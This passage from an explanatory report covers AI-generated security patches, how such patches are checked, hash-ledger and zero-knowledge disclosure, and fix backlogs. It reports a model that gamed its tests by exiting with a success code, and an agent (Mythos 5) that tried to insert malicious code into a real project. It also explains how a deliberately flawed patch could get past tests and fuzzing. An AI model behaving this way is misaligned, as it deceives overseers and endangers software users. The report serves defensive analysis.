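| Missing specialist knowledge | In Wireshark, agents confused the length a packet claims to have with the length the program has verified. |

The competing systems ran more checks before submitting a patch. The next table shows how many of their counted patches the organisers accepted.

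| Team | Counted patches | Accurate | PoVs tried before submission | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% | all it had | review by a model |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% | up to 15 per sanitizer | none |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% | all it had | none |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% | up to 5 | for patches without a PoV: review by a model, 25 seconds of fuzzing |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | up to 20 per vulnerability | review by a model, 5 minutes of fuzzing |
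| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% | all it had | none, and no project tests |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% | 1 | none |

Shellphish's perfect record covers only 11 patches. A system that was right 80% of the time would have about a 9% chance of getting 11 in a row right. Theori tried every PoV it had and still did badly. Its invalid patches, like Fuzzing Brain's, came mainly in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because of how the two systems generated and submitted patches.

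Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits had error rates of 16% and 21%, compared with 38% and 46% for the baseline agents. These rates are only loosely comparable because the organisers judged the teams' patches by running tests and PoVs from all the teams, whereas people read the baseline agents' patches. A reviewer might have rejected some of the teams' patches that scored.

Seven of the Java vulnerabilities received no correct patch from any team or baseline agent, and four of those seven were infinite loops. Most patching agents start from the stack trace of a crash, but a program that runs too long gives them little information to work from.

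### Results with newer models

In February 2026, Team Atlanta repeated the test on the same 63 vulnerabilities with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* covers ten combinations of model and agent software. Each agent had three attempts per crash and saw the error output if an attempt failed an automatic check. Team members then reviewed all 630 patches by hand.

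The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities (71%), up from 33 (52%) for Claude Code a year earlier, but about 20% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The weakest combination correctly fixed about 36, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong. By these figures, roughly 56 patches from the best combination and roughly 60 from the weakest passed the automatic checks, so those checks alone would have given no reason to prefer the better one.

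The team found 145 wrong patches that had passed every automatic check, and assigned some of them to more than one category. The most common problem, with 55 cases, was a change to normal behaviour, such as a correct check followed by an early exit that skipped later work. In 38 cases the agent had treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when the actual bug was an off-by-one error in a length calculation. In 28 cases the patch had a check in the right place, but the check was too weak.

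In four cases the reviewers could not agree whether the patch was correct, so even careful reading does not always settle the matter.

### The FLAWED study

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, published in August 2026, reported much worse figures and drew heavy criticism. FLAWED stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work for the password manager company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent vulnerabilities. These included Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that gives an attacker full control of a machine, and flaws in Chrome and the mail server Exim.

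The researchers combined three working environments with nine prompts for each vulnerability. In some environments the model could test its patch and try again, and in others it had only one attempt. The researchers put wrong information in some prompts to imitate a developer who has misunderstood the bug. The model wrote 20 patches per combination, 6,480 in total. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080.

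The first two figures in the table come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), and the other three come from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Clean fix | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but unrelated behaviour changed | 20.1% |
| At least one exploit path left open | 49.3% |
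| Flaw fixed, but a new vulnerability added | 2.3% |
| Path left open and a new vulnerability added | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were also fragile. In Spring AI, a Java library for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run commands. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input so that the known attack failed. The proper fix replaces the component with a restricted version. The models' patches leave the original in place, so an attacker who finds another way to write the input could still reach it.

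Better information helped only a little. The share of clean patches rose to 31% when the models were given only vetted, correct guidance about the flaw and its fix, and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. TechRadar reported 65% for models with proper guidance, which conflicts with 1Password's own figure. 1Password revised the paper in October.

One objection concerns the choice of bugs. In the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet says the team wanted severe vulnerabilities less than two months old, so that the models could not have learned the fixes in training. Each fix also had to involve several files, functions or paths through the code. Many real fixes are much simpler, such as the OpenSSL patch from January, which changed only a few lines. The results also varied greatly between the six vulnerabilities. Testing a thousand patches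 for each one measures the models' performance on those six precisely, but six are too few to estimate performance on others.

Other objections concern the test conditions. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that the models did not run at their highest reasoning setting. The review also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. This is consistent with the 26% figure, because a patch that blocks the supplied exploit passes a PoC check but may still leave another path open or break a feature.

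Trail of Bits is not neutral. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that the company partnered with OpenAI on a project to patch open-source software and previously employed all three FLAWED researchers. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, faults the FLAWED paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research.

According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), the original paper admitted that its grading system missed most of the defects it was built to catch. If so, some patches graded as clean may have been defective, and the true share of clean patches could be below 26%.

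The study is good evidence that current models often fail at complicated fixes under poor conditions, but weak evidence about ordinary bugs. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study did not include Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which those companies describe as much stronger at security work.

### Stronger checks

The simplest way to improve the check is to add more PoCs. One for each file format would have exposed patch A. It helps to withhold some of them from whoever writes the patch. When Le and colleagues gave an agent readable PoCs for 62 bugs in Go programs, the number of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' hidden tests rose only from 26 to 30. Most of the improvement was in handling the input the agent had seen.

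A tester can also fuzz the patched program, starting from the PoC. The fuzzer generates variations on the PoC, some of which may reach the flaw by another route. The tester should run any crashing input on the old version too, because the crash may come from an unrelated bug that was already there. Fuzzing does little to catch changed behaviour like patch B's, which never causes a crash.

A tester can look for such changes with differential testing, which means running the same ordinary inputs through the old and new versions and comparing the results. Decoding normal images with both versions of libavif could have revealed the wrong colours at the edges. But a fix has to change what the program does with at least some inputs, so someone has to decide which differences are acceptable.

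A second model can review the patch. Team Atlanta tried this by collecting patches from several agents and having GPT-5.3 Codex choose the one most likely to be correct. The team told the model only that every patch had passed the automatic checks. For vulnerabilities with at least one wrong candidate, the model's choices were correct more often than any single agent's patches at nearly every number of candidates from three to ten, and tied with the best agent's at the rest. Three candidates worked best on average. The team thinks a poor patch stands out more next to a good one.

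This method cannot help if every candidate is wrong, which can happen when models share a mistake. In one Wireshark challenge, many agents sized a buffer operation by the packet's declared length, which an attacker controls. A reviewing model may make the same error. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that the tool that checks code should preferably not be the one that wrote it.

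Formal proof is the only one of these checks that covers every input. Someone writes an argument in a precise language, and software checks every step. The argument for patch C is short. In both formats, the patched program copies the name only after confirming that n is at most 16, and the buffer holds 16 bytes, so no file can make the program write past the end. For a function this small, one can also prove that the old and new versions give the same result whenever n is at most 16.

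Proofs are much harder for large programs because the prover needs an exact description of every function the patched code calls and of anything else that can change the same memory. Proving the second condition also requires a precise statement of what must stay the same, and few projects have written down everything their users rely on.

Each of these checks adds something to the trusted base.

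| Check | What else has to be right |
|---|---|
| More PoCs | The decision that they all belong to this vulnerability |
| Fuzzing the patched program | The harness and the sanitizer |
| Comparing old and new behaviour | The choice of inputs and the rule for acceptable differences |
| Review by a second model | The model's judgement, including its resistance to misleading comments in the patch |
| Formal proof | The statement proved, the description of the programming language, the proof checker and the compiler |

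Some errors in the trusted base are easier to notice than others. If a PoC in the group belongs to another bug, a correct patch fails, and someone will probably investigate. But if a formal statement leaves out format 2, the proof still succeeds for patch A, so nobody has a reason to look again.

### CodeMender

Google has worked on AI patching for several years. Meta (2025) introduces a benchmark for patching crashes found by fuzzing and credits a Google report with pioneering the use of language models for this task. Google's early system fixed 15% of the bugs in the company's private collection.

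In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that combines several of the stronger checks. It uses Gemini models with a debugger and a code search tool to look for the cause of a vulnerability. It then tests its patch with fuzzing and differential testing, and can use SMT solvers, which check whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. A separate model compares the original and changed code to look for unintended effects. If it finds any, the agent revises the patch.

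In one of Google's examples, the crash report showed a buffer overflow, but the cause was elsewhere, in how the program tracked nested XML elements. The final patch changed only a few lines. An agent that only added a length check where the program crashed might have passed a PoC replay without fixing the cause.

CodeMender can also rewrite code to prevent a whole class of errors. In libwebp, a widely used image library, it added annotations that tell the compiler how large each buffer is. The compiler inserts a check before each access, and the program stops if an access would fall outside the buffer. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but can no longer use an overflow in the annotated code to take control of it. This protection works even if no one has found the overflow, provided the annotations are correct and the compiler inserts the checks properly.

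In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software, some to projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The announcement did not say how many patches they rejected, so the 72 accepted fixes do not show how often CodeMender's automatic checks passed a bad patch.

### Patches from an untrusted author

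A maintainer can delete a crashing input after replaying it, but an accepted patch becomes part of the program and runs on every user's computer with all of the program's permissions. Testing a patch also means running its author's code, so the test machine needs the same isolation as it would for a proof-of-concept script.

AI systems accidentally add vulnerabilities to code. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) examined patches for more than 20,000 ordinary software issues. It confirmed 135 new vulnerabilities in patches by Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, and 12 in the developers' patches for the same issues. On a smaller set, the newer GPT-5.4 nano added three vulnerabilities and the developers added two.

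A deliberate flaw is harder to catch, because its author can design it to pass the tests. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes patches that fix the reported bug and pass every test but contain a vulnerability, and warns that attackers could produce such patches on purpose.

In the parser example, a dishonest author could submit patch C, altered so that the program skips the length check if the name begins with eight particular letters. The PoC would no longer work, and all the project's tests would pass. A random name has a 1 in 2^64 chance of starting with those letters, so a fuzzer trying a billion random names per second would need about 585 years on average to find one that does. Some fuzzers can read the letters out of such a comparison while the program runs, but the author could prevent this by having the program compare a hash of the letters, which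 is impractical to reverse.

An exception like that would look strange to anyone who read the patch. A clever author would choose a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, such as trusting the length field of a packet in Wireshark. Many agents made that mistake with no sign of bad intent, so a reviewer who found it could not tell whether it was deliberate.

AI systems have also worked around tests without any plan to harm users. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a case from training, reported by Baker and colleagues, in which a model had to make a set of tests pass. It learned to make the program exit with a success code before the tests could run. Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI exercise was more worrying because the agent tried to get malicious code into a real project.

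Maintainers can limit the risk by refusing patches that also change tests or build files, and by asking for the smallest change that fixes the bug. They can also use the AI system's crashing input to demonstrate the bug and write the fix themselves, so that they don't have to trust the system's code. For complicated vulnerabilities, this may take little more work than reviewing the patch. Wheeler quotes the FLAWED researchers' argument that anyone who understands the code well enough to judge a patch with confidence could often have written a correct one.

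## Proving that a finding exists before it can be published

Anyone who runs a PoC can confirm that the vulnerability exists, but anyone who gets the PoC before a patch exists can also use it to attack. Finders therefore send it privately to the maintainers, and everyone else has to trust the finder's claim, often for months. When Carlini and colleagues announced in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, more than 99% had no patch yet, so they could describe only a few.

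In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch and that something about the data looked "fishy". He called it a big problem that Anthropic just said "trust us" instead of releasing details. A reader pointed out in the comments that the lack of data also weakens Schneier's own claim that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

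Two cryptographic methods can reduce the trust needed. A hash commitment shows that a finder had a particular document by a certain time. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the finder knows a crashing input, without revealing it.

### Anthropic's ledger of hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. A file's hash is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to make two different files with the same hash. A finder can therefore publish the hash now and the file later, and readers can check that the two match. Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes in April for reports and exploits they were holding back. On 22 May, Anthropic published a much longer list called its disclosure ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November.

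Each entry is the hash of a document about one finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the document contains:

- the finding's identifier and title, and the times of its discovery and of the record's creation
- the project, the commit and the location in the code
- the type of bug, and severity ratings by Claude and an outside security firm
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the bug
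- a hash of the PoC file, made with a different function, SHA-256

Even an extra space would change the hash completely, so Anthropic writes every document in a fixed form. Each document is in JSON, a text format for structured data, with the fields sorted by name and no spaces between them. A field with no known value is set to "null". Anthropic then applies the hash function SHA-3-512, which produces 512 bits. To commit to one document and later reveal another, Anthropic would need two documents with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

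A hash hides a document only if nobody can guess its contents. If the document contained just a project name and a type of bug, an attacker could hash every likely combination until one matched. Anthropic's documents contain descriptions too long to guess this way.

The separate hash of the PoC ties the document to one file. Without it, a finder could commit to a vague description and build a working PoC only after seeing the patch. The hash also lets Anthropic publish the document while withholding the PoC, and anyone who gets the PoC later can check that it is the original file.

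| Stage | What readers can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic reports the bug | The hash and the commitment date |
| After it sends the report to the maintainer | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of bug, usually with the full document |

To check a revealed entry, a reader downloads the document, computes its SHA-3-512 hash and compares the result with a copy of the ledger that someone saved before the reveal. The saved copy is needed because Anthropic controls the website and could change the document and the hash together. The commitment date can't replace it, because Anthropic takes the date from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it.

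For the wolfSSL flaw that lets a signature of two zeros pass, Anthropic gives a commitment date of 5 April and a reveal date of 20 May. The ledger went online on 22 May, so no reader could have seen the hash there before the reveal. A match between the document and the hash therefore doesn't prove that the document existed in April. As of late August, readers could not make this comparison for the flaw that allowed forged certificates. Anthropic had revealed that finding but withheld the document because it mentions other findings that were still secret.

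### Withdrawn entries and totals that did not match

A match with a saved hash proves that the text existed when someone saved the hash and has not changed since, but not that the bug is real. Carlini and colleagues admit that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Even an honest entry may lack a PoC. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a flaw that Claude found by analysing the code without running it, and includes no input to trigger it.

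Better evidence comes when a finding's details are revealed. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-0JRYQPCF · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), on a buffer overflow in wolfSSL, includes the code change that fixed the bug and the security firm Calif's verdict that it was real.

Readers also cannot tell from the hashes whether the list is complete, because a finding that Anthropic never entered leaves no gap. A dishonest finder could commit to hundreds of guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's rules make this visible, since it never removes a hash and marks abandoned entries as withdrawn. But an entry can be withdrawn because the finding was wrong, the bug was already known, or Anthropic edited the text and needed a new hash. If this happens before the reveal, readers see only the hash and the date and cannot tell which reason applies.

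In late August, Garrity counted 2,736 entries, of which 202 were fixed, 245 were withdrawn, and two were duplicates. He took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. The count doesn't refute that claim, because some withdrawals may only reflect edited text and fixes take a long time. But two was far too low a count of the duplicates. In November, Anthropic announced that many of its reported findings duplicated others. It marked the duplicates and stopped counting them, which lowered three of its published totals. Hashes don't prevent this double counting, because two descriptions of the same bug have different hashes.

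Garrity also found that Anthropic's figures did not agree with one another. In June, Garrity (2026) noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had announced 88 published security advisories but listed only 27 fixed findings. The ledger did not include CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw and the only CVE in Anthropic's April announcement, though the flaw was on the dashboard by November. Ten findings were still secret after the 90 days that Anthropic's policy normally allows. In August, the dashboard listed 421 patched findings, but the ledger listed 202. Anthropic's separate list of CVEs had 70 records, while the main ledger had 82. The reveal dates were misleading because Anthropic updated the ledger only in occasional batches.

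Some mismatch is normal. One FreeBSD finding has two CVE numbers, and one advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings. Anthropic also generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which may delay some updates. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the mismatch these reasons explain, so Schneier's complaint still has some merit.

### Proving a crash without showing the input

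Replaying a crashing input proves that it exists, but whoever checks the claim needs the input to run it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that the prover knows such an input and reveals nothing else about it.

A small example with remainders shows how this is possible. Suppose the prover knows a secret number w for which 2^w leaves the remainder 13 when divided by 23. (Here w is 7.)

1. The prover picks a random number r, say 5, and sends the remainder of 2^r, which is 9.
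2. The verifier picks a random number c from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The prover sends s, the remainder of r + c × w after division by 11, because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. Here s is 4.
4. The verifier checks that 2^s and 9 × 13^c leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 16.

The check works because 2^(r + cw) equals 2^r × (2^w)^c. The verifier learns nothing about w from s, because the random r masks w. Someone who does not know w can prepare an answer for only one value of c, and so has a 1 in 11 chance of passing. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing has almost no chance of working.

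Proving that a program fails takes a much longer calculation. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, built a system that does it in four steps:

1. Compile the program into a simple set of instructions designed for such proofs.
2. Run it on the secret input and record every step.
3. Build a circuit, which is a fixed set of additions and multiplications. It checks that each step follows from the one before, that each read from memory returns the last value written there, and that a vulnerability occurred.
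4. Prove in zero knowledge that the recorded values satisfy the circuit.

The check for memory errors resembles AddressSanitizer's, but it tracks only one address, which the prover chooses in secret. The prover also chooses where to place memory blocks, so that an overflow does not land undetected in another valid block. To prevent fake errors, the circuit rejects any run in which blocks overlap.

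Cuéllar and colleagues tested the system on three known flaws. Two were buffer overflows, one in FFmpeg and one in GRIT, which converts images for the Game Boy Advance. The third was Heartbleed, a 2014 OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read a server's memory.

| Program | Instructions in the program | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
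| FFmpeg | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 | 1,300,000 | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

These times come from a machine with 128 processor cores. An ordinary processor executes 1.3 million instructions in about a millisecond. The OpenSSL run originally had 25 million steps, but most of them did not depend on the secret input, so both sides could compute them openly and leave them out of the proof.

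Heartbleed can leak data without crashing the server, so the proof needed a rule for when a secret has leaked. The researchers modified OpenSSL to label a password with the connection it arrived on, then proved that the server sent it over a different connection. A verifier has to read those modifications and agree that they describe a leak.

In this protocol, the prover and the verifier exchange messages throughout, so the proof convinces only that verifier. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, built proofs that a finder can post for anyone to check. The proofs cover compiled programs for the MSP430, a small processor used in embedded devices. The system handles 216 instructions per second and produces 119 kilobytes of proof for each, so a run of a million instructions would take about 77 minutes and produce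 a proof of 119 gigabytes. DARPA (2021) described an early demonstration in which the team proved it could open a smart lock containing this processor, without revealing how.

Newer systems called zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs) can prove the result of a program written in an ordinary language such as Rust. The proofs are short and quick to check. But *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) explains that a zkVM cannot prove the expected output of a program that stops with a fault. To prove a crash, the finder would have to write a second program that simulates the first and reports its crash as a normal result, which adds steps to prove.

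Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, are a more promising use because their execution rules are public and exact. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how a finder could publish the blockchain's state before and after an attack, showing for example that an account lost its money, while keeping the transactions secret. RISC Zero's *Revolutionizing DeFi Security* presents a programming-contest prototype that proves one simple attack of this kind.

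### Why finders rarely use these proofs

Proofs about large programs still take a lot of computation, and much of the preparation is manual. Cuéllar and colleagues had to divide FFmpeg's code into parts by hand to make its proof practical. Someone must also choose exactly what to prove, and Green and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen statement can produce a valid but meaningless proof. For example, a proof of a crash caused by a faulty harness would still be valid.

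A zero-knowledge proof also reveals more than a hash does. The ledger can hide which project a finding concerns, but a proof's verifier must know which program contains the bug. In Cheesecloth, the verifier also learns a limit on the number of execution steps, and the choice of code to include may suggest where the bug is. Just knowing that a bug exists can help an attacker decide where to search. PostQuantum reports a similar criticism from Craig Gidney of Google, who argues that knowing a problem has a solution can remove the hardest part of solving it.

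Gidney was discussing a zero-knowledge proof that Google published in spring 2026. Google had designed an efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common type of encryption key and wanted to prove this without revealing the circuit. Its checking program ran inside a zkVM, simulated the secret circuit and counted the resources it used, including Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations on quantum hardware.

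Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the company forged a better result. Google's program did not check that the secret file was well formed, so Trail of Bits could give some operations an invalid type number. The program then carried out those operations but skipped the code that counts Toffoli gates. A second flaw allowed steps that are impossible on a quantum computer. The forged circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates, but the proof listed zero and passed Google's verification. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

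The zkVM can also have bugs. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes errors that let a dishonest prover pass off an impossible run as a real one. These errors tend to involve unusual cases, such as division by zero and overflow, which are also common in crashing inputs.

For most findings, the finder can convince the maintainers more simply by sending them the input in confidence. They need it anyway to find the cause and test a patch. Trail of Bits notes that a zero-knowledge proof can show users that a patch is important, but defenders still need the technical details once there has been time to install it.

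## How many confirmed findings get fixed

Maintainers who receive a crashing input in confidence still have to fix the bug. Two large AI bug-finding programmes publish running totals, and in both, most reports have not yet led to a fix.

### Anthropic's totals

Anthropic's dashboard covers what its models found in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
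| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produced, before anyone checked it. Six outside firms try to reproduce candidates, decide whether each is a real bug, rate its severity and write the report. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers, including those who have asked for unchecked results. Poireault (2026) put the number of these unchecked reports at nearly 5,000 in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, while the dashboard shows 3,225. Anthropic recently removed duplicates from its totals, which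 may explain the difference.

Because of these direct reports, the 5,087 reported findings include some that are not among the 6,009 confirmed ones. Maintainers had received only 1,862 of the confirmed findings, or 31%. Some of the other 4,147 need no report because somebody else had already reported the bug, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to send them.

The dashboard doesn't show how many of the 629 patches fixed confirmed findings. Even if all of them did, maintainers would have patched only about 10% of the confirmed findings, or 34% of those they had received.

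Anthropic calls the confirmed share of reviewed findings, 94.2%, its true positive rate. This share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the project's threat model excludes them or because applications rarely reach the faulty code. The rate therefore measures how often the firms judged a bug to be real, not how often a maintainer learned of a new vulnerability worth fixing. It also may not hold for the unreviewed candidates, since Anthropic prioritizes findings that look severe.

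### Why the patch count lags

By May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings, and maintainers had patched 97 (6%). By November, the patched share had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported findings without a known patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gave three reasons for the low count. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before it publishes a bug. Some projects fix bugs without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and probably misses some. Maintainers were also already overloaded, and Anthropic's reports added to their work.

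The 90-day period explains much less of the backlog in November. By then, the 1,596 findings reported by May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those findings, 967 would still have had no known patch. Some of these were presumably duplicates or mistakes, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without review by that point.

Garrity gives a much lower figure for fixes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts 217 fixed findings in Anthropic's ledger of hashes, only 15 more than in his previous analysis. Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches, and the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 in August to 629 in November, so the ledger seems to be a poor measure of how fast maintainers fix bugs. Garrity also found 442 CVE records for bugs credited to Anthropic, about twice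 the number of fixes in the ledger.

Poireault's article compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, a share of about 0.6%. That share is useful for judging how much of Anthropic's output has improved any software. Maintainers could not have fixed most of the candidates because they have never seen them, so it is fairer to judge maintainers by the share of the 5,087 reported findings that were fixed.

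Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 bugs with CVE records, one of them the SQL injection in Ghost. This suggests that the bugs found so far have done little damage, but his count leaves out bugs with no public record, which include most unpatched ones.

### Programmes that send fixes as well as reports

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits have run Patch the Planet since June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), HackerOne and the security firm Calif help with triage and disclosure. Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to search a project, then check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with the project's threat model, remove duplicates and reassess the severity.

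The engineers usually write the patches too, and the maintainers decide whether to accept them. Sometimes the maintainers prefer to write their own. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. Its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours of the private report.

An undated tally by Trail of Bits lists 2,055 reports on 72 codebases. Maintainers have merged fixes for 472 of them (23%), and fixes for another 207 (10%) are awaiting a decision. The other 1,376 reports (67%) have no patch. A separate Trail of Bits list of individual findings has slightly lower totals of 2,036 reports and 466 merged fixes. Trail of Bits notes that the total includes reports closed during triage. Those need no patch, so the backlog is somewhat smaller than the tally suggests.

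These totals also depend heavily on what counts as one finding. Well over 100 of the list's entries concern Scapy, a Python tool for creating and reading network packets. Dozens of those describe different malformed messages that stop the same packet-capture feature. A programme that grouped them by cause might report far fewer bugs in the same software.

GitHub and Microsoft were more selective in the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, which used Microsoft's MDASH system and produced 99 private reports for six projects. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), explains the steps. A Microsoft model did the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each, which took about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 bugs,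 but only 14 of the fixes had reached a release.

The programmes use different definitions of a fix, which affects any comparison.

| Programme | Reports | Fixes | Share | What counts as a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | The maintainer has released it |
| Patch the Planet | 2,055 | 472 | 23% | The maintainer has merged it into the source code |
| MDASH pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% | The maintainer has fixed the bug |
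| MDASH pilot | 99 | 14 | 14% | The fix is in a released version |

By the stricter definition, the MDASH pilot did only slightly better than Anthropic. The pilot's reports may be newer on average, so more releases could follow soon. The 56% is still encouraging, but it comes from six projects that already receive money from a GitHub security fund, and GitHub and Microsoft selected the 99 findings from thousands. The pilot doesn't show what would happen if they sent several thousand reports with the same care, which would take far more than seven people.

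Software projects had backlogs of unfixed bugs well before these programmes began. Google's syzbot has fuzzed the Linux kernel since 2017 and emails crash reports to kernel developers, often with a small program that reproduces the crash. Its public dashboard has listed hundreds of open bugs at a time, including many that anyone could reproduce. A reproducer makes a bug easier to investigate, but a developer still has to be responsible for the bug and have time to investigate it.

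### Where the delay lies

Much of the delay occurs before a finding reaches a maintainer. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identified human review as the main constraint. In November, about 28,400 candidates had neither received outside review nor reached a maintainer.

Accounts differ on how long fixes take. Stenberg says that curl's team needs hours to days to understand a report and decide whether it describes a vulnerability, and that the fix is usually quick after that. According to Anthropic's May update, some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches, and a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average.

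These accounts are compatible because Stenberg describes hours of work and Anthropic gives calendar time. Two weeks may include a few hours of programming and many days when the maintainer was busy with something else. The average probably understates the usual delay, because it can include only bugs that already had a patch. In May, that was 75 of the 530 severe bugs Anthropic had reported.

A report that takes a day to handle can still wait months if reports arrive faster than the maintainer can deal with them. If a project receives seven reports a week and its only maintainer can handle five, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 104 after a year. A new report then waits almost 21 weeks, even though handling it takes one working day. Cutting the time per report by a third would let the maintainer handle 7.5 a week, and the backlog would start to shrink. A working PoC or a usable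 patch therefore matters a great deal to a project near its limit.

The type of report also affects which step takes longest. Nobody had reviewed Anthropic's November batch for curl before it arrived, so curl's team had to assess every finding, and few needed a security fix. When an outside firm has already reproduced and rated a bug, the maintainer has less to assess, so designing the patch makes up more of the remaining work. In the MDASH pilot, a maintainer of Netty, a Java networking library, said that finding bugs was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. A maintainer of the image-processing software ImageMagick estimated that reading and understanding a security report had usually taken 30 to 60 minutes.

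Anthropic's totals offer some support for the view that fixing is slow. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, and at least 3,006 of those had no known patch. But a response may confirm only that the report arrived, so many of these bugs could still be waiting for assessment.

Maintainers have already merged 472 of the 679 patches available in Patch the Planet's tally, or 70%, which suggests that having a patch helps get a bug fixed. The engineers may have written patches for the easier bugs first, and the projects chose to take part, so other projects might accept a smaller share. The 1,376 reports without a patch show that writing good patches takes time, even for a programme that employs engineers to do it.

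Companies seem to fix their own code faster. Anthropic reported in its May update that customers used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software without having to go through volunteer maintainers. It doesn't say how many of the patches were correct.

More money for AI use would solve only part of this problem. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, with grants for patching widely used projects. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but the maintainer still has to find time to review it.

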